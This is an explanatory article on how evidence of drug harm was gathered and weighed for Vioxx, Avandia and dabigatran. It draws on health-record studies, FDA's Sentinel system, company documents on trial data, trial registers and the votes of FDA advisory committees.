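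The more cautious method gives regulators fewer false alarms, but it also misses more real harms, at least until they have more data. Röver and colleagues measured this tradeoff by simulating a set of six trials. When the drug was harmless on average but its effect varied substantially between trials, the method that assumed a single effect raised a false alarm 28% of the time instead of the intended 5%, while the cautious method did so 3% of the time. But when the drug raised the risk by 28% in every trial, the cautious method detected the harm in only 29% of simulations, compared with 51% for the single-effect method.

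### Did the FDA overreact in 2010, or in 2013?

Those who think the FDA overreacted in 2010 can point out that three misdiagnosed heart attacks could have overturned the result that first raised the alarm. The estimated increase in heart attack risk fell from 43% in 2007 to 28% when Nissen and colleagues repeated their analysis in 2010, and to 17% in the patient-level data. RECORD had no excess of deaths, and the Duke reviewers confirmed this. GlaxoSmithKline maintained throughout that Avandia was safe and effective when doctors used it appropriately. On this view, the restrictions drove hundreds of thousands of patients off a useful drug because of a harm that nobody had established, and the agency was right to lift them once the evidence of harm weakened.

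Nissen disagreed and called the reversal "regulatory hubris". RECORD was too small to rule out a 43% increase in heart attacks, and the Duke review could not add events that might be missing. The FDA accurately said that the data did not show an increased risk, but that is much weaker than showing that the risk was no higher. RECORD also compared Avandia with metformin and a sulfonylurea, whereas many patients considering Avandia could have taken pioglitazone instead. Pioglitazone also causes heart failure, but in PROACTIVE, a large placebo-controlled trial, patients taking it had fewer heart attacks, strokes and deaths combined (hazard ratio 0.84, P = 0.027). That was a secondary result, and the difference in the trial's main outcome was not significant.

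The 2010 restriction is easier to defend than the reversal because patients could take pioglitazone, a similar drug with better evidence about its effect on the heart. Most patients therefore had little to lose by avoiding Avandia, even if the suspicion turned out to be wrong. That was still true in 2013. The re-examination had made one flawed trial more credible, but nobody had produced new evidence that Avandia was as safe as pioglitazone.

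AJMC reported that most observers considered the reversal moot, and GlaxoSmithKline had not said whether it would market the drug in the United States again. Avandia was still available there in 2020, but UpToDate, a reference work that many doctors consult, advised against using it and described its effect on heart attacks as uncertain.

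## Health records: studies of patients in ordinary care

No large trial comparing Avandia directly with pioglitazone was finished. But hundreds of thousands of Americans were taking one drug or the other, and their insurers recorded the prescriptions they filled and the illnesses that put them in hospital. Researchers can use such records to compare two drugs without running a trial. The groups can be very large, and they include the older and sicker people whom trials often exclude. The weakness is that doctors chose which drug each patient got, usually for a reason, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected their health.

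### What can go wrong

Suppose neither of two painkillers harms the heart, but doctors believe drug A is gentler and give it to frailer patients. Each year 30 in 1,000 people with heart disease have a heart attack, against 10 in 1,000 people without it. If 60% of patients on drug A and 40% of patients on drug B have heart disease, the heart attack rates will be 22 and 18 per 1,000, and drug A will appear to raise the risk by 22%. This error, which comes from differences between the patients, is called confounding. Researchers can remove it here by comparing the drugs separately among people with and without heart disease, because within each group the heart attack rate is the same on both drugs.

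That works only if the records show who has heart disease. Insurance records seldom show who smokes or who buys aspirin without a prescription. But if smoking doubles the risk of a heart attack, it cannot make a harmless drug appear to more than double that risk, even if everyone on the drug smokes and nobody in the comparison group does. Large relative risks are therefore harder to explain away than small ones, which is why missing data on smoking did little to weaken the French insurance study of Mediator.

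Diagnoses can also be wrong, because researchers often rely on the codes that hospitals enter for billing. If the mistakes are equally common in both groups, they usually make a harmful drug look safer than it is.

### Vioxx in Tennessee and California

In 2002 Wayne Ray and colleagues at Vanderbilt University published a study of Vioxx in Tennessee's Medicaid program, which insures people on low incomes. According to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, they wanted to know whether Vioxx harmed the heart or naproxen protected it. The study covered 24,132 people who used Vioxx and 202,916 who used no painkiller of this type. Karha and Topol report that heart attacks and deaths from heart disease were 1.93 times as common among new users taking more than 25 mg a day as among non-users (P = 0.024). Ray's group found no increase at lower doses.

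David Graham, an epidemiologist in the FDA's safety office, ran a larger study with Kaiser Permanente, an insurer that also provides its members' medical care. The study, *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death in patients treated* (2005), covered 1,394,764 Californians who had filled a prescription for an anti-inflammatory painkiller between 1999 and 2001. Of these, 26,748 had taken Vioxx and 40,405 Celebrex, its main competitor.

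This was a nested case-control study, meaning the cases and controls came from the same defined group of patients. The cases were 8,143 people who had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease. The researchers matched each one with about four controls of the same age, sex and region, then checked what everyone was taking on the day the case fell ill. "Past use" in the table means a person's last prescription for any such painkiller had run out more than 60 days earlier.

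| Current painkiller | Cases | Controls | Odds ratio against Celebrex (95% interval) | Odds ratio against past use (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrex | 126 | 491 | 1 | 0.84 (0.67–1.04) |
| Vioxx, 25 mg or less | 58 | 188 | 1.47 (0.99–2.17) | 1.23 (0.89–1.71) |
| Vioxx, more than 25 mg | 10 | 8 | 3.58 (1.27–10.11) | 3.00 (1.09–8.31) |
| Naproxen | 367 | 1,409 | 1.36 (1.06–1.75) | 1.14 (1.00–1.30) |

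The result for high doses is based on only 18 people on high-dose Vioxx, ten cases and eight controls. If the drug were harmless, one would expect about two cases for eight controls. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Doctors tended to give Celebrex to sicker patients. Among the controls, 6% of those on Celebrex had been in hospital with heart or circulation problems in the previous year, compared with 3% of those on Vioxx. This difference made Vioxx look safer than it was. The odds ratio for Vioxx at any dose compared with Celebrex rose from 1.32 to 1.59 after the researchers adjusted for such differences.

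Kaiser's database had little information on smoking or aspirin, so the researchers telephoned a random sample of controls. Among the 817 who took part, 7% of Vioxx users smoked and 23% took aspirin, compared with 9% and 19% of Celebrex users. Only 81 participants were taking Vioxx, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference between the groups. But if smoking doubles the risk and 10% of Celebrex users smoked, about 62% of Vioxx users would have had to smoke for smoking alone to produce an odds ratio of 1.47.

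### Where the records agreed with the trials

Both studies found a clear increase in heart trouble at high doses, as VIGOR had. They also weakened Merck's explanation of VIGOR. The Tennessee study compared Vioxx with no painkiller, so naproxen could not account for the difference. In the California study, people taking naproxen had slightly more heart trouble than past users.

The records were less clear at ordinary doses. Ray's group found no increase, and Graham's Californian study found one that narrowly missed statistical significance. The APPROVe trial later showed that 25 mg nearly doubled the rate of clot-related events. Graham's result is compatible with this because its confidence interval includes a doubling.

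The research available in early 2004 could reasonably have seemed inconsistent. Karha and Topol list a Canadian study with 12,156 Vioxx users that found no increase in heart attacks but did not examine high doses separately. A Merck-funded study found 40% more heart attacks in the first month on Vioxx than on Celebrex (P = 0.005).

Health records conflicted most sharply with a trial in the case of Celebrex. In California, its users had slightly less heart trouble than past users of painkillers. But in December 2004 the US National Cancer Institute halted a trial of Celebrex for preventing bowel polyps, because heart attacks and strokes were 2.5 times as common as on placebo at 400 mg a day and 3.4 times as common at 800 mg. Part of the conflict may be due to dose, since many arthritis patients take less than 400 mg a day. But if some unrecorded difference between patients made Celebrex look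 too safe in California, comparing Vioxx with Celebrex would also have exaggerated the risk of Vioxx.

### How Merck and the FDA answered

*Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004) reports that Merck called each new study of records flawed and said that only randomised trials could settle the question. When Graham presented the Kaiser results in August 2004, the company disputed them, saying they were inconsistent with clinical trials (*Merck Defends Vioxx Against Charges of Cardiac Risks*, FDAnews, 2004). In its letter on the withdrawal, Merck (2004) still described randomised trials as "the best way to evaluate the safety of medicines".

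The FDA held a milder version of this view. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA office that approves new drugs, defended it at the hearing published as the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004). She said that some record studies suggested a risk, mainly at 50 mg, while others did not, and that heart attacks have many other powerful causes that are hard to allow for. She thought the long placebo-controlled trials already under way offered the best chance of an answer. Graham's supervisors had called his results "too preliminary", according to KFF Health News' *FDA Researcher Says Supervisors Delayed Vioxx Study That Found Cardiovascular Risks*. His estimate for high doses changed only from 3.7 to 3.58 before publication.

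Studies of patients in ordinary care warranted caution. Such studies had suggested that hormone therapy after the menopause protected the heart, and a large randomised trial then found that it did not. But as Topol pointed out, nobody was planning a dedicated heart trial, so insisting on trials left the question open indefinitely.

Even if the evidence was too weak to justify withdrawing Vioxx, it could have justified firmer limits on the high dose, since the record studies and VIGOR agreed on its risks. The 2002 label advised against long-term use of 50 mg, but Graham told the Senate Finance Committee that the advice did not change how often doctors prescribed that dose. According to the Kaiser paper, high doses made up 17.6% of US Vioxx prescriptions while the drug was on sale.

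### Avandia and pioglitazone in Medicare

Graham later used records to make the comparison that no Avandia trial had completed. In July 2010 he and his colleagues published a study of 227,571 people, with an average age of 74, in Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. All had started Avandia or pioglitazone between July 2006 and June 2009. EBSCO's *Rosiglitazone Associated with Increased Stroke, Heart Failure, and Death Compared to Pioglitazone* gives these rates; the last column divides one by the other:

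| Outcome | Avandia (per 100 patient-years) | Pioglitazone (per 100 patient-years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.83 | 1.63 | 1.12 (not significant) |
| Stroke | 1.27 | 0.95 | 1.34 |
| Heart failure | 3.94 | 3.00 | 1.31 |
| Death | 2.85 | 2.40 | 1.19 |
| Any of these | 9.10 | 7.42 | 1.23 |

Avandia was associated with one more of these events than pioglitazone for every 60 patients treated for a year. The excess of heart failure agrees with the trials, and it appeared even though pioglitazone causes heart failure too. But the difference in heart attacks, the subject of the 2007 alarm, was small. An earlier comparison of the two drugs in elderly patients, described by Medical News Today, found a similar pattern, with 15% more deaths and 13% more heart failure on Avandia but about the same risk of heart attack and stroke.

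Finding more deaths without clearly more heart attacks is odd. Some patients may have died of heart attacks before reaching hospital and been recorded only as deaths. The Avandia patients may also have been frailer in ways the records did not show, and a 19% difference in death rates is small enough for that to be plausible. Confounding could also have hidden some of Avandia's harm. The FDA issued its safety alert less than a year after the study period began, and doctors may then have steered patients with heart disease away from the drug. Median follow-up was only 105 days, according to NEJM Clinician.

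The FDA restricted Avandia two months after the Medicare study appeared. It later lifted the restrictions, relying on the RECORD trial. RECORD did not include pioglitazone, so its findings could not contradict the Medicare result.

### How early records could have exposed Vioxx

The data in the Kaiser study ended in December 2001, but Graham did not present the results until August 2004, five weeks before Merck withdrew the drug. Several groups have since tried to work out how soon a permanent monitoring system would have found the risk. Moslemzadeh and colleagues tested two methods on British records and cite a Danish study that tested two others:

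| Records | Method | Time from launch to a clear signal |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Case-time-control | 1.5 years |
| Britain | Case-crossover | 2 years |
| Britain | Nested case-control | 3 years |
| Denmark | Cohort (follows users and non-users over time) | 3.5 years |

A case-crossover study compares patients with themselves at different times, so lasting differences between people, such as a long history of smoking, cancel out. In Britain, 42% of patients had been taking Vioxx in the three months before their heart attack, stroke or heart failure, compared with 29% of the earlier three-month periods. But when a drug is new and its use is growing, people are more likely to be taking it later than earlier even if it is harmless. That probably inflated the British estimate after two years, which was 3.94 (confidence interval 1.88 to 8.25), compared with 1.83 for the whole period. A case-time-control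 study corrects for this trend by measuring it in people who did not fall ill, so the Danish result suggests that early detection was possible even after the correction.

Other studies found signs of harm earlier, but their evidence is weaker. In the European databases that Patadia and colleagues searched, the heart attack rate among people taking Vioxx was already 4.5 times the rate among people not taking it in the third quarter of 2000. Their method did not correct for confounding, and the ratio later settled at around 2. *The Tell-Tale Heart* reports that heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals were unusually high by January 2000, eight months after the launch, and that the excess disappeared within a month of the withdrawal. The researchers counted all heart attack admissions, whether or not the patients took Vioxx, and in 2000 nobody could have known which of many possible causes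 was responsible.

A monitoring system also has to account for repeated testing of its data. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) describes a test of one method for doing this, using past records from nine US health plans. The method gave a signal for four of five known drug harms, 13 to 39 months after monitoring began, and no signal for two drug-illness pairs with no known link.

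The British and Danish results suggest that health records would have shown a clear signal for Vioxx roughly between late 2000 and late 2002, plus the months it takes for records to reach researchers. Merck already had the VIGOR results in March 2000, so records would probably not have given the first warning. They would have been more useful for testing the naproxen explanation while Merck and the FDA were still debating what to put on the label.

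### Sentinel

In 2007 Congress passed a law requiring the FDA to build a system that could search the records of 25 million people by 2010 and 100 million by 2012. The agency created Sentinel in 2008, and by 2016 the system held data on 178 million people, according to Patadia and colleagues.

The records stay with the insurers and health systems that own them, and each converts its data to a common format. When the FDA has a question, it sends them a program to run, and they send back summary results for the agency to combine. Staff can count how many people started a drug and how many of them were later hospitalized with a particular diagnosis, then compare them with people on another drug. A simple count can take weeks, and a comparison that adjusts for differences between patients usually takes months, which is still much faster than the Kaiser study. But Sentinel relies heavily on insurance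 claims, so it has the same gaps in data on smoking and over-the-counter aspirin.

Under the 2007 law, the FDA can order a company to study a drug already on sale only if the agency finds that spontaneous reports and Sentinel will not answer the safety question.

Sentinel has also led to label changes. In *Intussusception Risk after Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* (2014), Yih, Lieu and colleagues used Sentinel's pilot version, Mini-Sentinel, to study the vaccine RotaTeq. They found about 1.5 extra cases of intussusception, a dangerous blockage of the bowel, per 100,000 first doses, and the FDA added the finding to the label. The main trial before approval vaccinated about 35,000 infants, so a risk of that size would have caused about half a case on average.

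### Dabigatran: an alarm that records calmed

Dabigatran (Pradaxa) thins the blood to prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. It went on sale in the United States in October 2010 as an alternative to warfarin, which doctors had prescribed since the 1950s. The FDA soon received many reports of serious and sometimes fatal bleeding, and in December 2011 it announced a review. Every blood thinner causes bleeding, so the agency needed to know whether dabigatran caused more than warfarin. It could not tell from the reports, because doctors are more likely to report a bleed on a new drug than on one whose dangers they have known for decades.

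The FDA used Mini-Sentinel to compare bleeding in new users of dabigatran and warfarin. *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013) gives the results. Bleeding in the stomach or bowel occurred 1.6 times per 100,000 days on dabigatran and 3.5 times per 100,000 days on warfarin. For bleeding inside the skull, the rates were 0.8 on dabigatran and 2.4 on warfarin. In November 2012 the agency announced that bleeding did not appear to be more common on dabigatran than on warfarin, and dabigatran stayed on sale.

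These figures did not adjust for differences between the patients, and one of them was misleading. *Cardiovascular, Bleeding, and Mortality Risks in Elderly Medicare Patients* (Graham, Reichman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 134,000 matched patients. Major bleeding in the stomach or bowel was 28% more common on dabigatran than on warfarin, but patients on dabigatran had 66% fewer bleeds inside the skull, 20% fewer strokes caused by clots and 14% fewer deaths.

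If the FDA had withdrawn dabigatran in 2011, many patients would have gone back to warfarin, and some would probably have died as a result. The agency could reasonably wait because it already had a trial of about 18,000 patients comparing the two drugs and could expect an answer from the records within about a year. In 2001 it had no such trial of Vioxx's effect on the heart, and nobody had scheduled one.

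## Company documents and control of trial data

Researchers can study health records without a sponsor's help, but in most drug trials the sponsor holds the data and can learn of a harm before anyone else. Most of the evidence on what Merck and GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) knew, and when, comes from internal documents that the companies had to hand over to plaintiffs' lawyers or congressional investigators.

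Company documents are good evidence that someone knew something on a particular date. They are weaker evidence of motive, and they rarely settle whether a drug caused harm. The people who select them are usually trying to win a dispute. Investigators reviewed more than 250,000 pages for the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010) and wrote about 15 pages. GSK replied that the report "cherry-picks information from documents". Outsiders cannot easily check that claim without reading the rest of the documents.

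A sponsor can control the evidence by withholding results, choosing how to define and count events, or deciding which studies to run. Withholding safety results from the FDA can be a crime. The other two are usually legal, and they are harder to detect because every published figure may be accurate.

### The heart attacks missing from the VIGOR paper

In November 2000 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a paper on VIGOR, Merck's trial of Vioxx against naproxen. The paper left out three of the 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group. Five years later the journal's editors warned readers of doubts about the paper but did not retract it. Their notice, *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), cited a memo of 5 July 2000 that lawyers had obtained by subpoena. The memo showed that at least two authors knew of the three heart attacks four and a half months before publication,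 while they could still revise the paper.

CMAJ reported Merck's answer that the three heart attacks came after a cut-off date set in advance. The trial stopped counting heart events on 10 February 2000 but went on counting stomach events for about another month. Thomas Schnitzer, an author from outside Merck, defended the earlier cut-off in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He said the trial's independent safety board had chosen the date without telling the investigators, and that the authors outside Merck learned of the extra heart attacks only six months after publication. He put the gap between the two dates at "two weeks or so". The journal's figures fit a month better, because the extra time added about 383 patient-years to each group of some 4,000 patients, or roughly five weeks per patient.

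Researchers fix cut-off dates in advance so that nobody can stop counting when the results look best. But the cut-off for heart events came a month before the one for stomach events, which favoured Vioxx because the last month could add to its benefits but not to its harms. The authors could have kept to the plan and reported the three later heart attacks separately.

Adding them raises the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.00 (95% confidence interval 1.68 to 20.13). All three patients were in the group that had no medical need for aspirin, for which the paper had reported no significant difference between the two drugs. Including them raises the relative risk in that group from 2.25 to 3.00, but the interval (0.91 to 12.78) still includes 1, so the paper's statement would have remained true, though less reassuring.

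The editors also found that someone had deleted data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before Merck's team submitted it. Schnitzer said the deleted table was empty.

The omission probably did little to delay the FDA, which posted the full count on its website in February 2001. It mattered more for doctors, who were more likely to read the journal than the FDA's briefing papers. The journal's editors had also known of the three heart attacks since 2001. They said they had assumed that the authors learned of the heart attacks too late to include them, but the editors could have told readers about them whether or not that was true. Berman notes in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* that the journal sold 929,000 reprints of the paper, mostly to Merck.

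### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck also tested whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Two trials, with 2,149 participants in all, compared 25 mg a day with a placebo. Psaty and Kronmal used court documents to compare Merck's internal count of deaths in these trials with the one it gave the FDA.

The counts differ mainly in how they treat people who stopped taking their tablets. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the group they were assigned to, even after they stop taking the drug. An on-treatment analysis counts only events that happen while people are taking the drug or shortly after they stop.

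| Count | Deaths on Vioxx | Deaths on placebo | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 (intention-to-treat) | 34 of 1,069 | 12 of 1,078 | 2.99 (1.55–5.77) |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 (largely on-treatment) | 29 of 1,067 | 17 of 1,075 | about 1.7 |
| Kronmal's analysis of the final data (intention-to-treat) | 57 of 1,069 | 29 of 1,074 | 2.13 (1.36–3.33) |

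In its report to the FDA, Merck concluded that the deaths did not point to a specific increased risk. On-treatment counts are defensible because a drug is less likely to have caused a death long after the patient stopped taking it. In the larger trial, 11 people assigned to Vioxx and one assigned to placebo died more than 48 weeks after stopping, and Vioxx seems unlikely to have caused most of those deaths. But on-treatment counts can miss later harm, as the original APPROVe analysis may have done, and the plan for these trials called for an intention-to-treat analysis of safety. Merck defended the VIGOR paper by saying that it had followed that trial's plan, but the company's report to the FDA on the Alzheimer's trials did not follow the plan for those trials.

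Even the milder figures worried the FDA. In December 2001 it asked Merck whether the larger trial's safety board knew about the excess deaths in the smaller trial (P = 0.026), and whether it had commented on the ethics of continuing. Merck replied that the larger trial had no safety board, that it had not told the ethics committees at the trial sites, and that the differences were most consistent with chance. The larger trial ran for about two more years, during which another 20 people on Vioxx and 12 on placebo died. Merck gave the FDA the intention-to-treat data in 2003. Its published papers listed deaths without a statistical test and described Vioxx as well tolerated.

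Kronmal had worked as a paid expert for people suing Merck. The company called the charges "false, misleading" or lacking context and said that it had provided complete data on the deaths, according to American Medical News (2008). But Merck's own statistician did the April 2001 analysis. It compared Vioxx with placebo and would have given the FDA strong evidence of harm a year before the label warning, while Merck was attributing the VIGOR result to naproxen. The analysis covered deaths from all causes, so it could not by itself show that Vioxx damaged the heart. In the final data, 21 patients on Vioxx and six on placebo died of heart disease.

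### What Merck's executives believed

Some of Merck's emails conflict with the confidence it expressed in public. On 9 March 2000 Edward Scolnick, the head of its research laboratories, wrote that the heart events in VIGOR "are clearly there" and were due to the way the drug worked, as the company had feared. In January 2001 he told the chief executive that nobody could prove that naproxen explained the whole difference.

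Other emails are more ambiguous. In 1997 a Merck scientist warned that barring aspirin from a trial would lead to more blood clots among Vioxx patients and "kill [the] drug". His reason was that Vioxx, unlike aspirin, does not block COX-1. He could have believed this without thinking that Vioxx itself caused clots, and Merck later explained the VIGOR results in the same way. Berman nevertheless treats the email as evidence that Merck knew of the danger.

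Merck's board commissioned its own inquiry in November 2004. John Martin, a former federal judge, led a team of 14 lawyers for 20 months at a cost of about $22 million. Merck released the team's report in September 2006. The team concluded that senior management had acted with integrity, but it also found "poor judgment and errors", including public statements that played down the risks, according to FDAnews' *Vioxx report clears Merck of ignoring risks*.

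Martin's team had access to millions of pages, so it depended less than outsiders did on documents that lawyers had selected. But it was working for the board. A securities lawyer with no part in the Vioxx cases told the Los Angeles Times (*Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*) that the conclusion was unsurprising because lawyers are "not paid to be impartial". The report is also hard for outsiders to check, because plaintiffs asked for the interview notes and drafts behind it and the judge refused. The judge did so because Martin's main purpose had been to help the company with possible litigation (*In re Vioxx Products Liability Litigation*, US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2007).

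### Avandia: what GSK knew and what it reported

In the autumn of 2005, GSK had pooled results from its own Avandia trials, covering 11,586 patients. Avandia raised their risk of myocardial ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) by a statistically significant 29%. In an update in the summer of 2006, which covered 14,237 patients, the increase was 31%. GSK gave the FDA the updated analysis in August 2006, nine months before Nissen and Wolski published their own pooled analysis. The FDA therefore shared responsibility with GSK for the lack of a public warning in the United States during those nine months.

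Nissen and Wolski could do their analysis because GSK had settled a lawsuit over another drug. In June 2004 Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, sued GSK, alleging that it had concealed trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children and teenagers. Some of those trials suggested that Paxil did not work and might increase suicidal thoughts. GSK settled that August for $2.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to post summaries of its drug trials online. These came to include summaries of many Avandia trials that no journal had published. Nissen had also asked GSK for patient-level data, but he refused its condition that one of its own statisticians do the analysis.

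The Senate investigators found that GSK had Nissen and Wolski's paper more than two weeks before it was published. Steven Haffner, a GSK consultant reviewing it in confidence for the journal, faxed it to the company on 3 May 2007. A GSK statistician re-ran the analysis by another method and concluded that there was "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings". A senior adviser wrote that "the numbers are the numbers". On the day of publication, GSK criticised the paper's methods and said it strongly disagreed with the conclusions.

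GSK could accept the calculation in good faith and still doubt that Avandia caused heart attacks. Its head of research also pointed to a study of health records, which GSK had commissioned, that found no significant problem. GSK's attack on the methods is harder to defend, because its own analysis had given a similar answer.

In July 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to failing to report safety data on Avandia to the FDA, as part of a $3 billion settlement that also covered other drugs. Between 2001 and 2007 it had left some data out of the regular reports that the agency uses to monitor drugs already on sale. The missing data included two studies that GSK had done because European regulators were worried about Avandia's effects on the heart. The Avandia charge led to about $243 million in fines. The plea did not establish that Avandia caused heart attacks. Sixteen months after the plea, the FDA ordered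 the removal of its limits on prescribing the drug.

### Deciding which studies to run

In 2000 Merck discussed a trial designed to measure Vioxx's effect on the heart. According to company documents that Berman cites, Merck saw no "compelling marketing need" for the trial and feared it would send the wrong signal about the company's confidence in the drug.

Merck's marketing division ran ADVANTAGE, another comparison of Vioxx with naproxen. It was a seeding trial, a trial whose real purpose is to get the participating doctors into the habit of prescribing a drug. The published paper left out some of the deaths. Its first author, Jeffrey Lisse, later said that Merck had designed and run the trial and written the first draft, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*.

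The planners of RECORD, GSK's long trial of Avandia, expected about 11% of patients a year to die or go into hospital for cardiovascular reasons, but by June 2005 the rate was about 3.5%. At that rate, a trial needs roughly three times as many patients, or three times as long, to give an equally precise answer. GSK described the low rate in its documents as an important limitation, yet in May 2007 its chief medical officer called RECORD the most compelling evidence of Avandia's safety.

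GSK considered another heart trial in 2005, mainly because a study of the rival drug pioglitazone was about to report. A briefing paper called for results by 2007 that would show Avandia was superior, and warned of a "commercial disadvantage in Europe". A commercial motive does not make a trial unreliable, and rivalry can produce useful evidence. Rivalry also leads companies to look for advantages over a competitor, and a trial designed to find harm may have no sponsor.

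### Trial registers and access to data

Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not on a public register before the first patient enrolled. This makes it harder for a trial with bad results to go unnoticed. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes an early trial of a heart-rhythm drug in which nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo. The researchers did not publish the trial at the time. Drugs of the same class probably went on to kill many thousands of Americans.

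A 2007 US law requires sponsors to register most drug trials beyond the earliest stage and to post results, generally within a year of completion. It allows fines of more than $10,000 a day. Posted summaries would not expose every questionable choice about what to count. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a large trial of Celebrex whose main paper gave six-month results showing fewer ulcers than on older painkillers. The authors already had 12-month results that showed no advantage. Outsiders need the full trial report or the patient-level data to find that kind of problem.

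The EMA began publishing the reports that companies submit with their licence applications in October 2016. It suspended most of this work in 2018, while preparing to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it in 2023. Researchers can apply for patient-level data through platforms such as Vivli and Yale's YODA Project, or through the GSK system that Wallach and colleagues used for Avandia. These platforms are slower to use than a public register, and companies can decline to take part.

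Compliance with the US law has been poor. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre of Oxford reported on 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and on time or late for 64%. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The FDA had not fined anyone by then, and it sent its first formal notice of non-compliance only in 2021.

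Even full compliance would have revealed only part of what Merck knew in April 2001. The smaller Alzheimer's trial had finished, so its results would have been due within a year, but the larger one continued until 2003. Outsiders are not supposed to see a trial's results while it is running, because the results could influence participating patients and doctors. An independent safety board can see them, which is why Psaty and Kronmal recommend one for every large trial.

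## Votes of FDA advisory committees

Between 2001 and 2013, FDA advisory committees of outside experts discussed the evidence on Vioxx and Avandia at five public meetings. Their votes do not bind the agency. The committees mostly discussed trials and record studies that FDA staff had already reviewed, so their votes were not further evidence that a drug did harm. A vote shows how the members judged the evidence presented to them, and the result can depend on who the members were and what the FDA asked.

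### How a committee works

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees. In *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined two of them, one on painkillers and one on drug safety. Each has 11 core voting members, including one who represents consumers, and most members serve for up to four years. The FDA can add temporary members for a single meeting. In *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that temporary members made up half of the voters at 88 drug meetings.

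Before a meeting, members declare investments, grants and other links to the companies involved. The FDA can exclude a member who has a conflict of interest, or grant a waiver if it needs that person's expertise.

The company and the FDA's reviewers each prepare briefing papers, which the agency publishes, and then present their cases in public. Patients and others may also speak, sometimes after the company has paid for their travel. The committee discusses written questions from the FDA. *Worst Pills, Best Pills* reports that the agency has generally put at least one of them to a vote. Members now vote at the same time, so that nobody can follow a colleague's lead, and then explain their votes.

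Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* that the wording of the questions varies considerably. For some drugs the FDA has asked whether it should approve them, and for others whether it should delay approval until the results of a trial are available. A member with doubts may find it easier to vote for a delay than against the drug.

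### Vioxx in 2001 and 2005

The first meeting on Vioxx's heart risk took place on 8 February 2001. Merck wanted the label to say that the drug was easier on the stomach. The FDA asked the arthritis committee how the label should describe the effects on the stomach and heart, what doctors should be told about adding low-dose aspirin, and whether more studies were needed. It did not ask whether Vioxx should stay on sale, and no member suggested withdrawing it. The committee recommended that the label mention both the lower risk to the stomach and the possible risk to the heart.

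According to Berman, when the committee was asked about more studies, one rheumatologist remarked that they "are always warranted", but the committee did not call for a heart trial. Nissen, a panel member, thought that naproxen might explain part of the difference in VIGOR and warned against overstating the risk on the label. Six months later he and two colleagues published the paper that called for a heart trial. Berman argues that the committee could have recommended one in February. A firm request from the FDA's advisers would have been harder for Merck to dismiss than a journal article.

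After Merck withdrew Vioxx, the FDA called a joint meeting of its arthritis and drug safety committees for 16–18 February 2005. It asked the 32 voting members whether the "overall risk versus benefit profile" of each of three drugs supported marketing in the United States. One of the three was Bextra (valdecoxib), Pfizer's second drug of the same type as Vioxx.

| Drug | Yes | No | Abstained | What happened next |
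|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrex | 31 | 1 | 0 | Stayed on sale with a boxed warning |
| Bextra | 17 | 13 | 2 | The FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw it |
| Vioxx | 17 | 15 | 0 | Never returned to the market |

Members could vote "yes" without thinking the drug was safe. The panel had agreed unanimously that Celebrex and Bextra increased the risk of heart trouble, but most members still thought that some patients should be able to take that risk. The panel's chair, Alastair Wood, said the trials gave a "far larger randomized safety signal" than those for any drug withdrawn over safety, MDedge reported.

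The FDA went against the majority on Bextra seven weeks later. *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Jenkins and Seligman, 2005), a memo by two senior FDA officials, explains why. The heart risk alone would not have justified withdrawal, because nothing showed that Bextra was worse than similar drugs. But Bextra could also cause severe skin reactions, and the FDA had received seven reports of deaths from these reactions. Doctors could not predict which patients would react. More than 20 other painkillers in the same broad class were on sale, and no study had shown that Bextra had an advantage over them. Rheumatologists on the panel had argued for keeping Bextra as one more option, but the officials, who knew the same facts, placed less value on having another option.

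After four members had left, the panel voted 28 to 0 to recommend that the labels of older painkillers mention the lack of long-term trials of their heart risk. Jenkins and Seligman cited this vote in support of a boxed warning on the whole class, a stronger step on which the panel had not voted. This was a fair use of the meeting, because many members had spoken in favour of such a warning.

The FDA's advisory committee supported Vioxx's return to the market by a margin of two votes, but its members disagreed about the conditions. FDA officials recommended consulting a committee again if Merck ever applied to resume sales.

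### Industry ties and the 2005 votes

A week after the meeting, the *New York Times* published an analysis by the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a frequent critic of the FDA and the drug industry. Ten of the 32 members had recently worked for Merck, Pfizer or Novartis, which was seeking approval for a similar drug. California Healthline's *10 Members of FDA Advisory Committee on COX-2 Inhibitors Had Past Ties* summarises the votes, which are given here as for and against each drug:

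| Drug | Members with ties | Other members | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bextra | 9–1 | 8–12 | 17–13 |
| Vioxx | 9–1 | 8–14 | 17–15 |

Without the votes of the ten members with ties, the panel would have rejected both drugs. The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. If ties had no effect on the votes, the probability of at least nine of the ten backing Vioxx would have been less than 1%.

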